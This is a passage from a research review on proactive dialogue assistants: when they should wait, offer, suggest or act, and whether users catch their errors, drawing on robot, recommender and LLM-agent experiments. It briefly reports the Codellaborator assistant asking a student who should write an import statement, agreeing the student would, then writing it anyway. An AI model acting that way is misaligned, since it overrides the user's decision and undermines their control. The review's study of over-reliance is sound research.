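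*A Plan-Based Model for Response Generation in Collaborative Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Chu-Carroll and Carberry, 1994) describes a prototype adviser for university students that applies part of this theory. The program treats each utterance as a proposal to add something to a shared plan. One side makes the proposal and the other evaluates it. If the evaluator rejects the proposal, it suggests a modification, which the first side then evaluates.

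In one example, a student wants to satisfy a seminar requirement and asks who is teaching AI. The system infers that the student plans to take AI to meet the requirement and so earn a master's degree. It works down from the most general action in this plan, checking whether each action contributes to the one above it, whether the student can carry it out, and whether there is a substantially better option. The plan fails because AI isn't a seminar course, and the system tells the student this. It doesn't name the teacher, since the answer no longer matters. A program that only answered questions would have given the name and left the student to enrol in the wrong course.

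The system and the student must agree that the proposal is faulty before the system can replace the course, and the system gives its explanation to reach that agreement. If the student disputes the explanation, the student's objection becomes the new proposal and the cycle starts again.

Another student needs a theory course and asks who is teaching CS621. That course would meet the requirement, but the system calculates that CS601 would suit the student better. For each of the student's known preferences, the system multiplies the strength of the preference by a score for how closely the course matches it, from 0 (no match) to 3 (exact match).

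| Preference and its strength | CS601 | CS621 |
|---|---|---|
| Meets between 10 am and 5 pm (6) | 6 × 3 = 18 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| Covers formal languages (5) | 5 × 3 = 15 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Has a heavy workload (3) | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Is moderately difficult (2) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Total | 43 | 29 |

The system recommends CS601 because it meets at 2 pm and covers formal languages and grammar, the two features that contribute most to its lead. Giving these reasons lets the student check them. Without the preference about class times, the totals would be nearly tied at 25 and 23. A student who doesn't mind starting at 8 am can say so after hearing about the class time, but would have no reason to bring it up if the system said only that CS601 was better. The explanation leaves out workload, on which CS621 is the better match.

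The prototype handled only part of a conversation. It took as input a set of actions that another component had inferred from the student's words, and it produced the logical content of a reply.

A year later, Chu-Carroll and Carberry's *Response Generation in Collaborative Negotiation* extended the model to disagreements about facts. In one example, the system says that Dr Smith is teaching AI next semester, and the user replies that he isn't, because he is going on sabbatical. The system weighs the evidence on both sides. It has good evidence that Smith has postponed his sabbatical until 1997, and somewhat weaker evidence that he won't be visiting IBM, where he would want to spend it. The sabbatical is the user's only reason to think Smith isn't teaching, so the system disputes it and cites the postponement.

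If the user's evidence had been clearly stronger, the system would have changed its belief. If the evidence on both sides had been nearly equal, it would have started an exchange of information so that both could reconsider, rather than guessing or arguing.

The system also objects less often under the later model. In the 1994 paper, a student says that Dr Brown is teaching AI and gives as evidence that he is a full professor, and the system objects that this is irrelevant. Under the 1995 rules, the system does not challenge a bad reason if it accepts the conclusion. This avoids interrupting the user, but they may use the same bad reason later and reach a wrong conclusion.

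### A proactive act as an inserted subdialogue

The university adviser responds to plans that its users have already formed. Kraus and colleagues studied an assistant that speaks before the user has chosen. They describe a task as a series of n steps. At each step the system presents the options, s, and the user makes a move, u:

(s₁, u₁), (s₂, u₂), …, (sₙ, uₙ)

A proactive act, pa, is a subdialogue that the system opens between the two, to influence what the user does:

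(s₁, pa(u), u₁), …, (sₙ, pa(u), uₙ)

Its position matters because once the user has moved, the system can only help repair the result. The formula fits three of the four acts well, but it fits intervention less well because the system makes the user's move itself.

| Act | What the user learns | Who decides | If the user stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, unless they ask | The user | The user carries on alone |
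| Notification | That the system has help to offer | The user, who may ask for the proposal or ignore the offer | The user carries on alone |
| Suggestion | The system's proposal and its reason | The user, by accepting or declining | The decision should stay open |
| Intervention | What the system has chosen, and why | The system | The system's choice stands |

A Suggestion calls for an answer, so its designer must decide what the system does if the user doesn't reply. The system may withhold help the user wanted if it treats silence as a refusal, but treating silence as consent makes the Suggestion a delayed Intervention.

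Designers can also limit which acts a system may use for a given decision. *User-centred Proactive Dialogue Modelling for Trustworthy Conversational Assistants* (Kraus, 2022) draws on earlier work by Maheswaran and colleagues that distinguishes permission requirements, which cover actions that need the user's authorisation, from consultation requirements, which cover decisions the system must hand over to the user. For example, a shopping assistant might need permission to spend any money and have to leave the choice of a gift to the user.

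### One decision through the four acts

Kraus and colleagues tested the acts with NAO, a small humanoid robot that sat beside a laptop while people planned do-it-yourself projects on the screen. In one project, a wooden nesting box, the user chose from four methods of joining the parts. The researchers had scored each method for suitability, effort and speed. The cordless screwdriver scored highest, with 30 points, and the nail gun scored 0 because it was unsuitable for the job.

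With None, the robot waits. If the user asks what it recommends, it proposes the cordless screwdriver because that is the quickest way, and asks whether to choose it.

With Notification, the robot offers its help without naming a tool. The user can ignore the offer and click any of the four methods. If they accept, the robot makes the same proposal and asks for the same confirmation.

With Suggestion, the robot starts by proposing a choice and explaining why, and the user accepts or declines. With Intervention, the robot announces that it has chosen the screwdriver because it is quickest, and the screen moves on to the next step.

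The robot's reason is the same in every case, but the cases differ in who starts the exchange and whether the user hears the reason before the choice takes effect.

This negotiation is more limited than the university adviser's. The user can accept or decline, and after a refusal the robot takes no further proactive action at that step. The user can still pick another tool on the screen, but can't explain the refusal to get a better proposal. If the robot used the adviser's cycle of proposal and modification, a user could reply that they don't own a cordless screwdriver, and the robot would look for the best of the remaining methods.

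### The same decision when the system is wrong

The researchers built the robot to propose only the best method, so that mistakes wouldn't affect people's trust in it. Participants rated it more competent and reliable when it used Notification than when it used Intervention, but they never had to catch a bad proposal. A robot could also give a true reason for proposing a worse method, such as favouring a nail gun because it is fast.

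- **None.** A user who doesn't ask never hears the bad advice, although they may pick the nail gun themselves with nobody to warn them. A user who does ask can still decline.
- **Notification.** The user can avoid the mistake by ignoring the offer, or by taking it up and then declining the proposal.
- **Suggestion.** The user hears the proposal whether they want it or not, and their answer is the only check.
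- **Intervention.** The choice has taken effect by the time the user hears of it. They can correct it only afterwards, and only if the interface lets them go back.

As with Alice's hotel booking, asking doesn't guarantee a better result. Suggestion reduces mistakes only if users correct more of them than they introduce. If the robot favours the wrong tool in 10 of 100 decisions, all 10 mistakes go through with Intervention. With Suggestion, the user might correct six of them but also replace three of the 90 good proposals with bad choices, leaving seven mistakes. If the user replaced eight good proposals instead of three, there would be 12 mistakes, more than if the robot had never asked.

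How many mistakes users correct depends partly on what the robot tells them. "The nail gun is fastest" is true but doesn't reveal the problem. The robot could add that it hasn't checked whether the boards are thick enough for nails, and that screws would take longer but can be removed if something goes wrong. The user then knows what to check and has an alternative. Even someone who knows little about tools can look at how thick the boards are.

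### Reasons that inform and reasons that persuade

In his thesis, Kraus bases his use of explanations on work by Nothdurft and colleagues. They pointed out that a proactive system can confuse people by acting in ways that don't match their idea of how it works. An explanation can help by justifying the action or by showing how the system arrived at it. For example, the robot could justify its choice by saying "The screwdriver is quickest", or show how it arrived at the choice by saying that it had compared four methods on suitability, effort and speed. By Kraus's account, Nothdurft and colleagues also found that explanations increased trust in the system. Kraus attached a reason to every Suggestion and Intervention.

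More trust is an improvement only when the system is trustworthy. If an explanation makes people trust a robot that favours the nail gun, they are more likely to accept a bad tool. An explanation meant to help users judge a proposal can therefore increase over-reliance.

Chu-Carroll and Carberry's 1995 model strengthens this objection because of how it picks its reasons. The system first predicts whether the user will believe a claim without support. If not, it looks for evidence that it predicts will convince them. When several sets of evidence would do, it prefers the one it is most confident in, then evidence that is new to the user, and then the shortest set. The preference for confidence gives some protection against weak arguments. The preference for novelty comes from studies which found that unfamiliar evidence persuades people best, but users can't check an unfamiliar fact against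 what they already know. The preference for short sets favours leaving out evidence for the other side.

The model's rules against manipulation forbid a collaborative partner from presenting false or misleading information or withholding facts for strategic reasons, and require it to change its mind when the other side has better evidence. These rules exclude deliberate deception but not honest error, so a system that is confident and wrong will still choose the most convincing case for its mistake and present it in good faith.

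Designers could have the system favor reasons the user can check, and add the strongest point against its own proposal. The university adviser would then say that CS601 meets at 2 pm and covers formal languages, but that CS621 has the heavier workload the student wanted. A fuller explanation takes longer to read, so it is best kept for decisions that are hard to reverse.

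## Experiments on how far an assistant should go unasked

How far an assistant should go unasked depends partly on how people react when it waits, offers help, proposes a choice or makes the choice itself. Kraus and colleagues gave several groups the same task and the same robot, but varied which of these four things the robot did. Other experiments have compared proactive and reactive versions of a canteen guide, a workshop assistant and a household robot. In nearly all of these experiments, the assistant was designed to give good advice. The results therefore show which kinds of help people trust and like, but little about whether dialogue helps to catch an assistant's mistakes.

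### Four ways of giving the same advice

Kraus and colleagues recruited 42 people in Germany, most of them students, to plan two do-it-yourself projects, the nesting box and a copper-tube wall candle holder, with advice from NAO. Each project had five steps, and nobody had to build anything. Participants saw how many points a method earned as soon as they chose it. Trust hardly matters when nothing depends on it, so the points gave them something to lose. Kraus, Wagner and Minker published the first results in 2020, and the 2021 article adds results on how trust changed during the session and how reactions varied between users.

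Each participant experienced only one of the four acts, so each group had 10 or 11 people. After each project, they filled in questionnaires that used scales from 1 to 7 to measure overall trust in the robot and five components of trust: competence, reliability, understandability, personal attachment and faith. Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor, whose model the researchers used, treat competence, reliability and understandability as judgements of how well a system works. Attachment and faith are feelings that take longer to form.

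The table below gives the significant differences for competence and reliability. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05).

| Rating | Nesting box | Candle holder | Both projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Notification above None (p < 0.001) and above Intervention (p = 0.038) | Notification above Intervention (p = 0.038) | Notification above Intervention (p = 0.028) |
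| Reliability | Notification above None (p = 0.028) | Notification above Intervention (p = 0.032); None above Intervention (p = 0.044) | Notification above Intervention (p = 0.020) |

Suggestion is missing from the table because its ratings didn't differ significantly from those of any other act. The four groups didn't differ significantly in overall trust either, which Kraus and colleagues attribute to the short session. The article also reports that participants found Notification more competent than None across both projects, with t = 2.00 and p = 0.036. Those figures don't match, because with groups of this size t = 2.00 gives a p of about 0.06, even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

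Participants gave Intervention low ratings for competence even though the robot always picked the method worth the most points. Kraus and colleagues think this was because participants found it too obtrusive. If they are right, the competence ratings partly reflected how obtrusive the robot was, and an unobtrusive robot with poor judgement might score well on the same questionnaire.

Notification also involved the longest conversations, with four turns if the user accepted the offer. The experiment can't show whether participants liked the more natural exchange, as the researchers suggest, or the freedom to ignore the robot.

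Kraus and colleagues expected Notification and Suggestion to earn more trust than None and Intervention, and they recommend both. The evidence for Suggestion is how trust changed during the session. In the Notification (p = 0.003) and Suggestion (p = 0.016) groups, trust in the robot after the nesting box was significantly higher than the trust in autonomous systems in general that participants had reported before the session. In the None group, trust rose significantly only between the nesting box and the candle holder (p = 0.015). Trust did not change significantly in the Intervention group.

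This is weak evidence for a difference between the acts. A change can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two groups hardly differ, particularly with ten people in each. The comparison also mixes a questionnaire about autonomous systems in general with one about NAO.

With groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. The researchers found no difference in trust between Suggestion and Notification, but this is weak evidence that people trusted them equally. The differences they did find are probably overestimates. Participants found Notification easier to understand than Suggestion or Intervention.

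### Difficulty or practice

The None condition did badly on the nesting box, but on the candle holder participants rated it more reliable than Intervention. Kraus and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the candle holder was harder, so advice was worth asking for, whereas on the nesting box asking seemed a needless extra step. Participants did rate the candle holder as more difficult (2.48 against 1.94 on a seven-point scale), but both ratings are low, so the two tasks were both fairly easy for them.

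The other explanation is practice. People whose robot never spoke first may have needed a whole project to learn what it could do, while a robot that offered help made this clear from the start.

Everyone planned the nesting box before the candle holder, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of practice. If difficulty explains the result, an assistant can more safely wait on hard tasks, because people will ask for help. But if practice explains it, the assistant should offer help more often to new users and less often once they are familiar with it.

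### Two robots with hidden operators

Two other groups ran experiments in which a hidden person controlled the robot. In one, Rau, Li and Liu (2013) had people work with a robot on a sea-survival task. Kraus and colleagues report that participants trusted the robot more when it was reactive than when it was highly autonomous, which agrees with the poor ratings for Intervention. But Rau and colleagues compared only two levels of autonomy, so their result can't show whether a robot that offers help would have done better than one that waits.

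Peng and colleagues (2019) compared three levels of proactivity in a robot that helped people make decisions while shopping. *Including Social Expectations for Trustworthy Proactive Human-Robot Dialogue* (Kraus, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) describes the levels. At the low level, the robot was reactive. At the medium level, it gave proactive help only after the user confirmed they needed it. At the high level, it made recommendations without confirmation. Participants found the medium level the most helpful.

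Kraus and colleagues cite this result in support of both Notification and Suggestion, but a robot that checks whether someone wants help before recommending anything comes very close to Notification. One that recommends without checking resembles Suggestion at least as much as Intervention. Read this way, the shopping study supports Notification and gives a reason to doubt Suggestion.

### Choosing the moment

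The NAO study also varied when the robot spoke. In one project, it spoke at steps one, four and five, eight seconds after the screen appeared, and the participant could not choose a method before then. In the other, it could speak at any step, but only if the participant had neither chosen a method nor asked for help within 12 seconds. Kraus and colleagues took this delay as a sign of insecurity and expected that offering help in response to such a sign would increase trust more.

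Participants did not perceive a significant difference between the two kinds of timing, so the researchers left timing out of the analysis. The study therefore doesn't show whether timing matters. A pause may only mean that someone is comparing four pictures. The researchers concluded that elapsed time is a poor trigger and suggested tracking mouse or eye movements instead. LookOut waited longer when messages were longer, but NAO used the same time limit for every user and every step, so its failure is evidence only against a fixed limit, not against other ways of timing help.

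Kraus tried other signals in his thesis. An assistant for a learning task used video of the user's face to detect confusion or frustration, a workshop assistant used sensors in a drill, and a household robot responded to events around it. (The thesis's remaining experiment on these acts is the NAO study itself.)

*Was that successful?* (Kraus, Schiller and colleagues, 2020) describes Robert, a workshop assistant that gave novices step-by-step instructions for building a wooden key rack. A neural network used the cordless drill's movements to distinguish seven states, including drilling, screwing, changing the battery and lying unused. Its accuracy was 91% in a separate experiment with 12 people. If the drill lay still for three minutes during a step that needed it, Robert asked whether the user wanted help. If Robert detected drilling, it asked whether the drilling had been successful and,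 if not, offered a video.

Robert also started a short conversation after important parts of the job. It asked whether the user was satisfied, what they had liked about the work and what they thought of the instructions.

The researchers recruited 33 people and analysed the results of 26, of whom 12 had worked with the proactive version and 14 with one that only responded to requests. Sessions lasted 1.5 to 2.5 hours. Overall trust at the end was 4.52 out of 5 with the proactive version and 4.18 with the other. Neither this nor any other rating differed significantly between the groups. Trust rose significantly during the experiment in the proactive group (p < 0.01) but not in the other (p = 0.71). Kraus and colleagues conclude from this that the proactive assistant built trust significantly better, which is the same weak inference as in the NAO study.

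Even a real rise in trust would be hard to interpret, because the researchers meant the questions about the instructions to draw users' attention to Robert's competence and reliability. Asking people what they liked about an assistant may improve their opinion of it without making it more useful.

More encouragingly, annoyance ratings were almost identical in the two groups, although only one version interrupted people. Kraus and colleagues think this was because users could ignore Robert or end a conversation at any point.

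The questions about drilling were supposed to prevent failures, but the researchers measured opinions, not mistakes in the finished racks. They also excluded a participant who gave up and another whose system malfunctioned, both of whom a study of failure would have had to count. Robert's questions checked the user's work, whereas proactive dialogue in the narrower sense would have let the user check Robert's decisions.

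### Experience, personality and gender

When Kraus and colleagues analysed women and men separately in the NAO study, they found significant effects only among the women. For the nesting box, women rated Notification as more competent and reliable than None. For the candle holder, they rated both None and Notification as more reliable than Intervention.

The women had less do-it-yourself experience than the men and scored higher on neuroticism and conscientiousness. Kraus and colleagues suggest that proactive help may matter most to people who are inexperienced, goal-driven or insecure. But these traits varied with gender in the sample, and the researchers did not test separately whether any of them predicted the ratings. Dividing 42 people by gender and then by act also leaves only about five in each group.

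The results with Robert point the same way. Women were more satisfied with the proactive version than with the reactive one (6.32 against 5.14 out of 7, p = 0.01). Men were slightly less satisfied with the proactive version on average, but the difference was not significant, and there were only five men in each group. The women had again used fewer power tools, and Kraus and colleagues think the more experienced men may have felt patronised. They add that Robert's female voice may have affected how men took its guidance on a stereotypically male task.

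Experience is the more plausible explanation, since novices have more use for unrequested tips than experts do. It is also easier to test than the others. Researchers could assign novices and experts of both sexes to each act, or train some participants beforehand.

### Recommending a meal

Kraus, Fischbach and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Explicit and Implicit Proactive Dialogue Strategies for Conversational Recommendation*, had 19 people use a canteen guide on Amazon's Alexa for about five minutes a day over five weekdays. The reactive version answered questions about menus and prices. The two proactive versions did this too, but opened each conversation by recommending a meal. The explicit strategy based its recommendation on a list of favourites that users made themselves, while the implicit strategy used a list built automatically from what users asked about.

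| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Reactive | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 4.25 | 5.54 | 5.36 |
| Match with what users expected | 3.67 | 4.38 | 5.21 |
| Motivation to use the guide | 5.28 | 6.22 | 6.19 |
| Acceptance | 4.09 | 4.79 | 4.30 |

People were significantly more motivated to use either proactive version of the guide than the reactive one. Only the explicit version was significantly more satisfying than the reactive one, and only the implicit version matched users' expectations significantly better. Acceptance didn't differ significantly, and the two proactive versions didn't differ significantly from each other on any rating.

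These results favour proactive help more clearly than the NAO study does, but the comparison was less fair. In the None condition, NAO would still give the same recommendation if asked, whereas the reactive canteen guide could not recommend anything. Its lower ratings may only mean that people like recommendations, whoever starts the conversation. The groups also had only six or seven members each, and the paper mentions no correction for multiple comparisons.

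The implicit strategy could also be wrong about what users wanted. It counted every request for details as a sign of interest, so if someone asked the price of a cheeseburger and decided against it, the guide still became more likely to recommend one. Kraus and colleagues recognised that errors do more harm under this strategy, but they did not report how often its recommendations were wrong or whether people followed them.

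### Matching the act to the situation

In all these experiments the assistant followed the same policy throughout, and Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that this made NAO seem rigid. A household robot might reasonably offer to put away the shopping but throw out an empty bottle without asking. Kraus and colleagues tested this idea with a robot called Kurt and 163 people recruited online.

Participants watched videos filmed from the point of view of someone at home with Kurt, and chose that person's replies when the film paused. A hidden operator had controlled the robot during filming. Kurt's behaviour varied in four scenes. In four of the groups it used the same act in all of them, while in the fifth the researchers chose an act to suit each scene:

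| Scene | Act in the adaptive version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user comes home with groceries | Suggestion | People have their own ideas about where things go |
| A phone call interrupts the user's reading, and the newspaper stays on the table | None | The user hasn't finished with it |
| The user asks for a cola and there is none | Notification | Kurt doesn't know what else they like |
| The user leaves an empty bottle on the table | Intervention | Anyone would want it thrown away |

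Participants rated Kurt after the newspaper scene and again after the bottle scene. The type of behaviour had a significant effect on trust both times (p = 0.040 and p = 0.047), but no two groups differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They still accepted their hypothesis that adapting to users' expectations increases trust, partly because the adaptive version scored highest.

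That score is each person's trust in Kurt minus their general trust in autonomous systems, which was measured beforehand. Adding the average general trust back to the average score gives the original average trust rating for Kurt.

| Version | General trust beforehand | Difference for Kurt | Trust in Kurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97 | +0.15 | 5.12 |
| Notification | 5.10 | +0.12 | 5.22 |
| Suggestion | 5.26 | +0.11 | 5.37 |
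| Intervention | 5.01 | −0.22 | 4.79 |
| Adaptive | 4.83 | +0.43 | 5.26 |

The adaptive version ranks first in the corrected scores, but Suggestion ranks first in the original ones. The adaptive group happened to be the least trusting at the start, which raises its difference score. Some correction for this is sensible, but a result that changes with the method is not strong support for adaptation. When asked how adaptive Kurt was, participants gave the adaptive version 5.29, lower than Notification, Suggestion or Intervention.

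Intervention has the lowest trust by either calculation, which agrees with the NAO study, although the difference here isn't significant. Notification was the best act in the NAO study, but with Kurt, people trusted it about as much as None and Suggestion.

The changes between the two questionnaires are more informative about when an act is appropriate. Trust rose significantly only in the Adaptive (p = 0.036) and Intervention (p = 0.029) groups, where Kurt had just thrown away the bottle without asking. In the None group, where Kurt did nothing about the bottle until asked, ratings of Kurt's competence fell significantly (p = 0.011).

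A well-placed Intervention may therefore explain the rise in the adaptive group, even if adapting in the earlier scenes made no difference. The pattern fits Horvitz's rule for acting without asking, because almost anyone would want the bottle gone and a mistake would do little harm. Significant changes within groups can mislead here too, so this explanation is more a suggestion for a better experiment than a finding.

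The researchers also knew how each scene would go when they picked the acts. A working robot would have to infer from its sensors whether someone had finished with a newspaper. Kraus and colleagues propose that the robot fall back on a medium-level act, such as Notification, when it isn't sure.

### When the help was unwanted

The newspaper scene comes closest in these experiments to testing whether people stop an assistant from making a mistake. The character says aloud that he hasn't finished reading, so the researchers intended any tidying to be unwelcome. In the Suggestion group, 23% accepted Kurt's offer to clear the paper away. In the Intervention group, where Kurt said what it was doing and started, 20% let it carry on and the rest told it to stop.

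Asking first therefore prevented no more unwanted tidying than acting with a warning. Kurt moved slowly enough for people to stop it. Asking first would matter much more for actions that take effect at once, such as NAO's Interventions, making a payment or sending an email.

Unexpectedly, 65% of the None group asked Kurt to take the newspaper away without being prompted. So did 54% of the adaptive group, whose robot also waited in this scene. In the Notification group, the figure was 41%. Kraus and colleagues report no significance test for these percentages, but the gap between None and Intervention is far too large to be likely due to chance. They suggest that people are more willing to change their minds when a robot stays in the background. Another possibility is that when the film paused to offer a choice between asking for help and ignoring the robot, people picked the option in which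 something would happen.

If many participants wanted the table cleared, some of those who refused under Suggestion and Intervention turned down help they would otherwise have requested. The researchers decided in advance what the character wanted and did not ask participants what they wanted themselves, so we can't tell from this scene which refusals were correct.

The other experiments offer even less evidence about errors. Kraus states that he designed all the prototypes in his thesis, including NAO, the learning assistant, Robert and the thesis version of the household robot, as expert systems to keep the risk to users low. The canteen guide could make a bad recommendation, but at worst the user would get a lunch they didn't like. Kraus and colleagues cite the experiments by Peng and Rau for their findings on helpfulness and trust, not for any errors that people caught.

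Even in the newspaper scene, the mistake was easy to spot because participants had just heard that the character was still reading. A mistaken proposal to use the nail gun would be harder to spot. If these experiments had included such proposals, participants might have missed the most errors with an act they rated as trustworthy.

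## Experiments with language-model assistants that can be wrong

NAO, Robert and Kurt gave advice that their designers had worked out in advance. Large language models make unplanned mistakes, so experiments with assistants built on them can show whether people catch those mistakes. Researchers have run such experiments with programming assistants that offer code without being asked, and with assistants for errands and literature searches that show a plan the person can change. In the largest experiment, people trusted flawed plans as readily as sound ones.

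### Unrequested help with programming

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, built a programming assistant on GPT-4o and put it in a chat panel beside the code. When the programmer paused for five seconds, or ran code that produced an error, the assistant offered suggestions such as a bug fix or a new feature. Each appeared as a one-sentence summary that the programmer could open, copy or ignore. This design falls between Notification and Suggestion, because the programmer learns roughly what the help is but nothing changes until they take it.

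Sixty-five students each wrote Python for 20 minutes with one of three proactive assistants and for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant. The basic proactive version left at least 20 seconds between offers and showed three suggestions at a time. Another added a preview of how a suggestion would change the code. The persistent version waited only five seconds between offers and showed five suggestions.

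| Proactive version | Increase in test cases passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18% | 90% |
| With preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

All three increases were statistically significant. Students got more done with the persistent version even though fewer than half of them wanted it, so preference is a poor guide to whether help works. (The researchers also removed some guiding instructions from the persistent version, so its unpopularity may not be due to frequency alone.)

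Test cases come closer to measuring failure than trust ratings do, because a program that fails a test either contains a mistake or lacks a feature. But this comparison has the same weakness as the canteen guide comparison. The ordinary chat assistant couldn't see the student's code, so the gain may come from access to the code rather than from speaking first. Chen and colleagues also didn't count how many wrong suggestions students accepted. When students explained their preferences, they complained about irrelevant suggestions but never mentioned incorrect ones.

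The proactive versions may also have prevented some failures by getting students to check their own work. On the tasks that involved building a small system, a third of the students' programs included tests when the assistant was proactive, compared with 13.3% when it wasn't.

In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested Codellaborator, a GPT-4 assistant that could write in the programmer's file without asking. Eighteen computer science students each built three small Python projects, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They used a version that responded only to requests, one that sent messages and edited code on its own initiative, and one that also had a visible cursor and a status bubble to show what it was doing.

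| Average per version | Only on request | Proactive | Proactive and visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption, 1 to 7 | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of the assistant's actions, 1 to 7 | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| Seconds spent interpreting each response | 34.5 | 19.8 | 18.7 |

Students found both proactive versions significantly more disruptive than the one that waited. According to the paper's abstract, the visible cursor and related features reduced disruption, but the difference between the two proactive versions was not significant (p = 0.131).

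Pu and colleagues suggest that students needed less time to interpret proactive help because it arrived when it was relevant. They may instead have read it less carefully. Half of the students came to rely on the assistant to write code while they observed and reviewed. One of them noticed paying less attention to what the assistant was writing, and another student said that the generated code looked "very convincing". Students passed every test in 50 of the 54 projects, so there were too few failures to tell which explanation is right.

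The assistant acted unasked 398 times. Students used 53% of these actions, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. Pauses were a poor cue for when to act, as they had been with NAO, because students who stopped typing were often thinking through a problem. A student running the program was a better cue, and students used 67% of the help that followed. Yet most users of Chen's basic version were happy with an assistant that spoke up during pauses. The likely reason is that a one-line summary in a side panel is easier to ignore than a change to the file someone is thinking about.

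Codellaborator could also ask a question and then disregard the answer. It asked one student which of them should write an import statement. The student chose to write it, and the assistant agreed but wrote it anyway.

### Trusting and repairing a plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured directly whether people recognise an agent's mistakes. Its 248 participants, recruited online, were given six errands to complete with an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each main step into one action. Its plans were flawed for three of the errands and sound for the other three.

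One group could not intervene. A second could add, delete, split or reword the steps of the plan. A third could check each action during execution and approve it, comment on it or replace it. The fourth could do both. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. They earned a bonus of five pence for every good plan and every correct result.

In the table below, the trust column covers the two groups that couldn't edit the plan. The last four columns show how often each group got a correct result.

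| Errand | Plan | Trusted the plan | No control | Edited plan | Checked actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set an alarm | Sound | 94–97% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 84–87% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
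| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 87% | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Average trust was 87% for the flawed plans and 87% for the sound ones. If half of 100 plans were flawed and people approved them at these rates, about 87 would go ahead, and half of those would still be flawed. These participants were close to the user whose "yes" carries no information. The flawed plans were also for errands that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so participants had an extra reason to be wary of them.

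A plan's quality didn't always determine its result. The flawed plan for the credit card worked 78% of the time without any help, so people who trusted it were usually right about the outcome. The sound plan for the trip nearly always failed, because the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Overall, about a third of the errands with a sound plan went wrong during execution, so a person could have good reason to approve a plan and still get a bad result.

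The currency errand is the clearest test because the plan never worked unless someone changed it. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and exchange 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. The tutorial had explained this limit, and the editor had a button for splitting a step. Even so, only 10% and 13% of people in the two groups that could edit the plan got a correct result.

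Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. Together they deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Their changes slightly raised the quality of the currency plan, from 2 to between 2.3 and 2.4 on a five-point scale, but lowered that of the sound plans, which had all started at 5, to between 4.3 and 4.8.

People who could edit only the plan got worse results than those with no control on five of the six errands, but the decline was statistically significant only for the alarm. They got better results on the sixth errand, currency, and that difference was also significant. He and colleagues excluded four people who each produced more than three low-quality plans, so the full sample's edits probably worsened results slightly more than reported.

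Checking actions worked better on the trip, where people could compare a specific itinerary with the request. It raised the share of correct results from 6% to only 23%. The differences between the groups were not significant when averaged over all six errands.

Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people who intervened at either stage were less confident in that stage's outcome. Their lower confidence may have been an improvement, though, since nearly half of all the results were wrong.

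### Approval without checking

He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because they looked plausible. The plans were clearly organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. People might naturally check a plan against the request, and the currency plan passes because it mentions both transactions. Its flaw lies in how the agent turns a step into an action, which the text of the plan doesn't show. To find it, a user has to remember the rule from the tutorial and apply it to every step, whereas approving the plan takes almost no effort. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

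Over-reliance can keep proactive dialogue from preventing failures. The agent announces what it is about to do, and the person has a chance to object but doesn't, so the failure still happens.

People were better at spotting the currency mistake once it had happened. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, every result was wrong. Only 11% and 20% of these people had distrusted the plan, but 48% and 44% distrusted the outcome after the agent carried it out. Just over half still believed both transactions had gone through. With real money, those who noticed the mistake at this stage would have been too late to prevent it.

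Some people notice an assistant's error and don't correct it. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a prototype web agent that shows an editable plan, lets the user take over the browser and asks permission before risky actions. Twelve people used it to run three tasks at once, including a search for tuna recipes and a comparison of ticket prices for an aquarium. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and called that "probably good enough". Another saw that it was taking prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

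The first decision is reasonable, since a missing recipe does little harm and fixing the list takes time. The second is harder to defend, because the user knew of a reason to doubt the answer and could have quickly checked it on the official website. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how common either reaction is. The accuracy improvement that *Magentic-UI* reports comes from tests with simulated users.

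Participants in that study edited plans mostly to add their own preferences, not to correct mistakes. *Cocoa* (2024) presents a similar design for academic research, in which the user and the agent divide the steps of a plan and the user can correct the output of each step. Sixteen doctoral and postdoctoral researchers used it with a GPT-4o agent to work on open questions from their own projects. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and removed about 15% of the papers, topics and other items the agent produced.

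The researchers found the agent easier to steer with these tools than through an ordinary chat (a median rating of 4 out of 5, against 3) and about as easy to use, but they didn't rate its output as more useful. *Cocoa* doesn't report how many of their edits corrected an error, so the share of steps they changed doesn't measure how many failures they prevented. Although the system assigned some steps to the user by default, most participants handed every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because they lacked time.

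These experiments suggest that people are better at correcting a plan when the error concerns something they know. Users know which restaurants they like, and researchers know which papers belong to their field, but few people know how an agent turns a sentence into an action. The experiments used different people, tasks and models, so this is still a hypothesis to test. If it holds, an assistant should use dialogue to ask about the user's wishes and circumstances, and its designers should find other ways to catch its technical mistakes.

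### Getting people to check

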